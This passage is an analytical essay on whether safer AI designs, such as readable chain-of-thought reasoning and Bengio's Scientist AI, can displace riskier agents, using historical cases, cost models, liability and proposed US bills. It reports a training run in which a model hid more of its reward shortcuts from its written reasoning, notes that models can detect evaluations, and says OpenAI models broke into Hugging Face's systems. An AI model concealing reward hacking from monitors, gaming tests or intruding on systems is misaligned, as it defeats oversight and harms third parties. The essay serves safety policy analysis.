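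Companies have since made some commitments. OpenAI's main one is not to reward or punish what a model writes while it reasons, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide anything there. Pachocki (2026) restated this rule in *An Alien Mind*, three days after Astra's release, and said that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's monitorability tests for others to use. Google also avoids penalising a model's written reasoning, a policy that Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

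These commitments concern training and testing, and none rules out an unreadable design. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the report about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

The closest thing to a binding rule is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the code turns the 2025 request for reporting into a filing to the AI Office. But signing the code is voluntary, and reporting a loss of readability does not commit a company to preventing it. Redwood Research has proposed that companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow, but this would also be voluntary. So *t* is currently close to zero, apart from the criticism a company can expect.

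In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own rule by grading the written reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in how well people could monitor the models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern.

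### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

Estimates of *V* vary widely. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. If that were true of leading models, a company that refused to loop its models would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same result. Kahn doesn't name the studies, and one of the matched comparisons found that looping made a model worse overall, so the upper figure is doubtful as a general estimate.

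Making a model's reasoning easier to monitor can raise costs even without a change of architecture. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by OpenAI researchers, compares larger models that reason briefly with smaller ones that reason at length. A smaller model can match a larger one's ability this way and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power in total. To take invented prices, if a large model needs 1,000 tokens at 4 cents per thousand and a small one needs 10,000 at 1 cent per thousand, the small model's answer costs 10 cents instead of 4, and the customer probably waits longer for it.

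However, readable reasoning also benefits the company that pays for it. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened. A developer that gave up readable reasoning would find it harder to repair its own product, so *h* is well above zero.

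Unreadable reasoning is also commercially attractive because competitors can't copy it to train their models, but a company can keep readable reasoning from competitors by hiding it from customers. OpenAI has hidden the raw reasoning since its first reasoning model, though Pachocki says the main purpose was to avoid pressure to tidy up the text and that preventing copying was secondary.

### Losing the benefit without changing the design

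Readable reasoning is useful only if it reflects what the model is doing. Google accidentally tested this in a small training run that contributed to none of its products, when a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Talk of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. These results come from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

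If the model took 26 per cent more shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The model could still write plain English throughout. This was one small run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a commercial model.

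The British assessment is broader. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to forecast how AI might become harder to oversee (*Loss of Oversight*). By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had tested new models and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

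One such property is how little a model can do without writing. The institute gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems estimated to take 6 minutes. Astra's looping may account for part of the jump, which makes it an awkward example.

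OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps to separate the causes of reduced monitorability. Better pretraining and some architectural changes make models more capable without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow, though its measures are imperfect. Pachocki adds that agents now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, so it is getting harder to keep the reasoning separate and unsupervised. A company could therefore refuse every design with unreadable reasoning and still lose much of the benefit of monitoring.

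### How the five views fare so far

The first view fits this case well. Leading companies have kept written reasoning without a law requiring it, while the alternatives offered uncertain gains, and OpenAI adopted a limited form of looping that seemed worthwhile. The fourth view also fits, because customers had no part in the decision and mostly can't see the raw reasoning, so a few companies are choosing for everyone. The race models give some reason to doubt that these companies would keep readable reasoning if abandoning it offered a large gain.

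Models learn from human writing, and developers have built their training methods, monitors and tests around text. This early lead protects readable reasoning more against Coconut, which would make much of that work useless, than against looping, which reuses nearly all of it.

The second view has hardly been tested, because no binding limit exists. It implies that companies will do little research on keeping stronger models readable until a rule gives them a reason. OpenAI already does some of this research, which counts slightly against the view, although the company may partly be preparing for rules it expects.

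As for the fifth view, OpenAI says that being able to monitor its models is a core part of its case that they are safe. If a company releases agents it would otherwise have held back because it can read their reasoning, and that reasoning then becomes less informative, the safeguard will have increased the danger. Nobody has shown that this has happened.

| View | What would count against it in this case |
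|---|---|
| Users switch when they lose little | Companies voluntarily keep reasoning readable for years at several times the cost, or abandon it for almost no gain |
| Binding limits create the substitute | Without any law in prospect, companies find a cheap way to keep much stronger models readable |
| An early lead decides | A leading company moves to a design like Coconut soon after its first success in a large model |
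| Whoever sets the defaults decides | The leading companies all keep reasoning readable, but most users move to unreadable models from elsewhere |
| Safer technology moves or adds to danger | Serious harm from agents falls as their use grows, and investigators can credit monitors that read the reasoning |

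## What decides between these views, and how AI compares with the historical cases

It may be years before readable reasoning helps to choose between the five views. Most of the historical cases are over, which makes them easier to compare. The table lists the circumstances that the views emphasise, with AI agents in the last row. "Value of being first" is what a company or country gains by getting ahead with the more dangerous technology.

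| Dangerous technology | Penalty for the safer one | Who bore the harm | Who chose | Gatekeeper or binding limit | Substitute ready? | Value of being first | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic gases in home refrigerators | Near zero with R-12 | Households | Manufacturers and households | Neither | From 1931 | Small | Nearly complete in about a decade |
| Nitrate X-ray film | Small | Patients and staff | Hospitals | Fire rules after 1929 | Yes | None | Slow, then fast after a disaster |
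| Nitrate cinema film | Large until 1948 | Staff and audiences | Film industry | Fire codes that allowed nitrate | From 1948 | None | Complete soon after 1948 |
| CFCs in spray cans | Very small | Everyone | Manufacturers and shoppers | Bans from 1978 | Yes | Small | Nearly complete |
| CFCs in cooling | Large at first | Everyone | Chemical and equipment makers | Treaty of 1987 | No | Small | Nearly complete, with new hazards |
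| Light-water reactors | Uncertain | Mostly neighbours | US Navy, then utilities | Government backed light water | No | Large | Almost none |
| Triple DES | Only the cost of switching | Companies and customers | Companies | NIST allowed both ciphers | Yes | None | Slow |
| SHA-1 on the web | Very small | Web users | Website owners | Browser makers | Yes | None | Nearly complete within three years of the first warnings |
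| Steel mills in coal mines | None | Miners | Mine owners | Neither | Yes | None | Complete, but owners opened gassier seams |
| BPA | Small with close relatives | Consumers | Manufacturers | Limits on BPA by name | Close relatives only | None | Partial, with a similar hazard |
| AI agents | Unknown | Users and strangers | AI companies and their customers | A few companies; no limit on agents as such | No | Large, but disputed | Undecided |

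A small penalty was not enough to make users switch. Hospitals kept buying nitrate film and companies kept using Triple DES, although the alternatives were about as good or better. But no safer technology in the table took over while its penalty was still large. CFCs in cooling look like an exception because the entry describes the substitutes before the research that followed the treaty reduced their penalty. The second view explains why people improved the substitutes, and the first explains why users switched once the substitutes were good.

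Light-water reactors are the only historical case where being first was very valuable, and the only one with almost no displacement. That is a worrying precedent for AI, but it is a single case, and the liability cap and the poor state of the rival designs could also explain why so little displacement occurred.

### The entries for AI

The performance penalty is unknown because nobody has built a full Scientist AI. Bengio expects none, while sceptics expect a large one on the practical tasks that agents now do.

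AI can harm both its users and strangers. A company whose agent deletes its files bears the loss itself, but when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company. In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI companies collect the rewards of powerful systems while society carries the worst risks. They estimate that the companies spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety. That ratio would make sense if the harm falls on others, but also if the companies believe safety research is cheap.

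AI companies decide what kind of system to build, and their customers decide how much to use it. A few companies could therefore act as gatekeepers, but unlike Google when it rejected SHA-1, they make their money from the technology they would have to restrict. No substitute is ready, since LawZero has not yet demonstrated its first product.

The last two entries, on limits and on the value of being first, are the most open to argument.

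### Is the safer AI weaker at equal cost?

Looped models looked excellent when researchers compared them with models of the same size, but much less so when they matched computing power. Comparing by size alone could also make Scientist AI look better than it is, because it would query its predictor several times before each action. A fair test would match the computing power used for training and for each answer. It would also use long practical tasks, where a predictor that has never practised is most likely to struggle.

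A cost comparison should also count the user's own losses from accidents. Suppose an agent and a safer system each cost $2 per task, the agent succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks and the safer system at 72 per cent, and each failure costs the user $10 to put right. The agent then costs $4.00 per task on average and the safer system $4.80. But if 1 in 100 of the agent's tasks also does $100 of damage to its user, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the safer system's, the averages become $5.00 and $4.90. The safer system is then slightly cheaper for the user, even without counting harm to other people.

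Bengio's planned comparison of small models would begin to test these views. If researchers repeated it at several sizes, a gap that narrowed as the models grew would undermine much of the sceptics' case, while a widening gap would weaken Bengio's. One disappointing prototype would settle little, just as single demonstrations of rival reactors did.

### How much a few months are worth

The race models suggest that a developer might refuse even a small penalty if only the winner gets anything. How small is small depends on how far apart the competitors are, so it helps to convert the penalty into time. If a safer design needs *k* times as much computing power for the same result, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every *T* months, then

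delay = *T* × log₂ *k*.

With *T* = 12, a developer falls about 25 days behind if its design needs 5 per cent more computing power, 3.2 months behind if it needs 20 per cent more, and a year behind if it needs twice as much.

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that the leading American developers are usually no more than a few months apart and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. So a 5 per cent penalty would usually leave the order unchanged, while a 20 per cent penalty could move the leader out of first place.

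Anthropic has accepted a delay of roughly this kind. To improve its security and alignment work, it postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. By the same formula, a six-week delay is equivalent to needing about 8 per cent more computing power. Parekh adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and other measures, so investors did not seem to regard it as ruinous. One morning's trading is weak evidence, however, and the company describes these steps as experiments. A permanent penalty would also be harder to bear than a single postponement, because it would apply to every model.

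Market shares over the next few years could settle the commercial part of this dispute. If companies that fall three months behind regularly win their customers back, being first is worth less than it is in the race models. No such record can settle the value of reaching superhuman AI first, since that would happen only once. The best available evidence on that is what developers do when a delay is expensive.

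### Could anyone check a limit?

Sandberg compared attempts to ban or restrict technologies and found that none of the bans was fully effective. Bans and restrictions tend to work, Sandberg found, when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in private and have strong reasons to.

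Training a leading AI model requires huge data centres, so it is fairly easy to detect. But many people want these models, and no single authority covers all the countries that could produce them. Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training it, and turning a predictor into an agent may take only some extra software. A limit on training large models would therefore be much easier to check than a limit on using them as agents.

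It is also hard to define what to restrict. Chemists have made designer drugs that fall just outside legal restrictions, and manufacturers replaced BPA with similar chemicals. A law against "agents" would encourage developers to sell something that does the same work under another description, such as a predictor that recommends each step to a program that always accepts it.

One of Sandberg's examples shows how to enforce a limit indirectly. A 2006 American law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites, without outlawing online gambling itself. Some people got around it, but it kept a large market aimed at Americans from growing. The equivalent for AI might be a legal duty on companies that rent out computing power, which are few and easy to find.

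Inspectors of CFCs and HFCs also had an independent check, because scientists can measure how much of these gases has built up in the atmosphere and compare it with what countries report. AI agents leave no such trace. Even with Astra, a product on sale, its maker and outsiders argued publicly about what its design did. Inspectors inside the companies could see much more than outsiders.

A regulator could test whether inspectors can detect violations of a limit on training by asking a company to prepare twenty training runs and secretly break the rules in five of them. If the inspectors found all five with few false alarms, the limit would look practical. The test would be less informative about a company seriously trying to deceive them.

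### Replacement or sales aid

Sceptics worry that a safer AI would work as a guardrail and increase harm by helping to sell agents. An example with invented numbers shows that it could increase sales without increasing harm.

Suppose that without the safer kind of AI, people would use 100 units of riskier AI, each doing one unit of harm. The safer kind replaces 20 of these units, leaving 80. It also serves as a guardrail for the rest, which makes customers more willing to use agents and raises that use by 30 per cent, to 104 units. If the guardrail cuts the harm per unit by a quarter, total harm is 104 × 0.75 = 78.

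| | Riskier use | Harm per unit | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safer AI | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Safer AI as a substitute only | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Safer AI as a substitute and a guardrail | 104 | 0.75 | 78 |
| The same, with a limit of 50 units | 50 | 0.75 | 37.5 |

Riskier use has gone up, but harm has gone down. People who wanted the safer AI to reduce the pursuit of agents would call this a failure, while those who wanted fewer accidents would call it a success. The guardrail contributes very little to the reduction in harm. The substitute alone would have brought harm down to 80, so additional use offset nearly all of the guardrail's benefit.

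Limiting riskier use to 50 units changes this, because the guardrail then cannot increase that use and the whole reduction in harm per unit counts. The limit alone would bring harm down to 50, and adding the guardrail would bring it down to 37.5. These figures assume that everybody obeys. If another 10 units moved to unregulated suppliers without the guardrail, harm would be 47.5, still well below 78.

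The result would be worse for rare disasters if the guardrail stopped a smaller share of them than of ordinary accidents. The example also leaves out the possibility that the extra sales could pay for developing more capable agents, which would raise the harm per unit later.

A supplier could test directly how a guardrail affects sales by offering it to half of its business customers, chosen at random, and comparing how many tasks each half gave to agents over the following year. It should also ask who or what did the additional tasks before. If people or simple programs did them, the guardrail has increased the use of agents. If unguarded agents did them, it has only moved the work to safer agents.

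### Does displacement only buy time?

If Bostrom's conjecture is right and people eventually obtain every important capability, Scientist AI could at most delay dangerous agents. Sandberg concludes that somebody will eventually develop deadly technologies that are cheap and easy to hide, even if they are banned.

A delay is more valuable if researchers use it to find a reliable way to control agents. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of finding one in each year of delay. Their chance of success is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, after five years and 88 per cent after twenty, so a long enough delay would be nearly as good as prevention. If the annual chance were 1 per cent, the chance after five years would be only about 5 per cent. The value of displacement therefore depends on research that displacement does not itself produce, although in Bengio's plan the safer AI would help with it.

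Sandberg also reports the argument that delay prolongs our exposure to risks from other technologies, such as engineered diseases, which a safe superhuman AI might reduce. People who accept this argument want to develop AI cautiously but quickly. They disagree with advocates of delay mainly about how likely a disaster that AI could have prevented is each year, and how likely we are to solve the control problem each year. Nobody has good estimates of either probability.

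The historical cases suggest that displacement lasts as long as the reasons for it. Flammable isobutane came back as a refrigerant once governments cared about the climate, while sulphur dioxide did not because nobody had any further use for it. If agents remained more profitable than the safer AI, companies would always have a reason to return to them, and a rule against doing so would have to stay in force indefinitely. A fall in the cost of building a dangerous agent would be an early warning sign. If small groups could afford to build one before defences existed, displacement among the large companies would only have delayed the danger.

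### What could supply the pressure

Most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people other than the developers, so developers need some outside reason to take it into account. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that emerging technologies tend to develop toward profitable uses, and that regulations change which uses are profitable by rewarding some and punishing others.

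Government purchasing is one way to do this. An agency could make it a rule to buy an agent only if a less autonomous system could not do the job. The slow spread of IPv6 suggests that government purchasing can start a change without completing it, and agencies are only some of the customers for AI.

Liability would reach more companies. In October 2026, Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls in Europe for liability rules after incidents with AI agents. An earlier proposal, the AI Liability Directive, had been withdrawn.

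Whether developers switch to a safer kind of AI depends heavily on whether they pay for all the harm they cause or only for harm caused by carelessness. Suppose an agent does expected harm of 20 to strangers, careful precautions would reduce this to 12, and a safer kind of AI would reduce it to 2. Switching costs the developer 8. If the developer pays only when it has been careless, it takes the precautions, pays no damages, and gains nothing by switching. If it pays for all harm, switching saves it 10 in damages and costs 8, so it switches. Liability for carelessness therefore gives developers a reason to make their agents safer but not to switch to a different kind of AI, unless courts decide that choosing an agent was itself careless.

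Amodei favours liability based on fault and thinks that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from it. He also thinks liability is insufficient without regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that liability is not enough, because no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe and the prospect of paying therefore deters companies less than it should.

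Insurers could turn liability into a yearly premium that is lower for safer designs. To set those premiums, they need records of past losses, which exist for ordinary accidents but not for rare disasters. Their refusal to cover AI could also favour a safer design if it were the only one a customer could insure.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would instead use the tax system, with a credit for safety research, incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety. They think this would be easier to pass than rules that seem to hold back American companies in a race with China. In the rule of choice, the consumer incentives reduce the cost of switching, and taking back tax benefits works as a charge (*t*). The research credit is less selective, because it would help a company improve its existing agents as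 much as replace them. An ordinary tax credit is also worth nothing to a non-profit that owes no tax.

Public funding can go directly to such an organisation, as Canadian and German money does to LawZero. Solar power is an encouraging precedent for a substitute that starts at a large disadvantage. Sandberg notes that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11 per cent of its original level. But these reductions came as sales grew, so even if grants paid for a first version of Scientist AI, it would still need customers before it could improve in this way.

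### The American bills and Amodei's proposal

Limits on riskier systems are the most direct form of pressure. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced models, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. Amodei had published his own principles for a law at the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

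| Proposal | Who would test models | What developers would need | Limit on the speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | None directly |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Approval before release | None directly |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Compliance with government safety standards | Regulator could limit the growth of capabilities or the resources for development |
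| Amodei's principles | Government or licensed third parties, plus evaluators inside companies | Risk assessments before training and internal use as well as release | Waiting period, and safety gains to match new capabilities |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. According to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it also includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, and leaves states free to pass stronger laws. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028.

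Amodei opposes a pause in AI development but proposes a waiting period meant to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which exempts safety and security work. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as wanting a law because one defector is enough to endanger the public, even if most companies behave safely. The same problem kept websites on SHA-1, since no site could protect itself by switching alone.

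None of these proposals favours predictors over agents as such. They regulate models according to how capable and dangerous they are, so a Scientist AI at the frontier would face the same tests as an agent. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a preference, with a power to require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research, which is one use of agents. A predictor that only answered researchers' questions would presumably still be allowed.

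Amodei's final principle could indirectly help a safer design by blocking the training or deployment of more capable models that lack matching gains in safety. A developer with good evidence of safety could then go ahead while others waited, making safety a competitive advantage instead of a disadvantage. That depends on whether regulators accepted an argument such as Bengio's theorem as evidence, or only test results. The waiting period, by contrast, would delay a predictor just as long as an agent if both helped to design their successors.

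Amodei's strategy is for competitors to copy Anthropic's safety practices, which isn't displacement either. He says this does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

Amodei also has a stake in the outcome. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and a company in the lead may gain from rules that make it harder to catch. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a draft bill that the company was circulating in October for being weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The November principles go considerably further, since they include the power to block training inside a company.

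Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor so far.

### Governments may choose the wrong design

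A government that favoured one kind of AI could make a bad choice permanent. The US government helped light-water reactors win before anyone knew how the alternatives would perform. Officials can also misjudge what a technology is for. Sandberg recounts that Soviet military censors in the 1960s let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no value in it, and that American engineers later used it for a stealth bomber.

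Established industries may also influence the choice. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy producers lobbied for the ban. An AI company could similarly persuade a government that its own design was the safe one.

The usual answer is to regulate results instead of designs. A government could set a maximum probability of serious harm and let developers meet it however they liked. This works well for refrigerants, because chemists can measure their toxicity and flammability, but less well for AI, because leading models can often detect when they are being tested. A rule based on behaviour in tests might reward a model for recognising the test. The obvious remedy is to look at how developers built the model, but then the government is judging designs again.

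A public funder could at least divide its money among several safer designs. Suppose that one design has a 20 per cent chance of working if it receives all the money, and that each of three designs has a 10 per cent chance if they share it. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the three works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. NIST took a similar approach to quantum-resistant signatures, so it had already standardised two other schemes when HAWK failed in July 2026.
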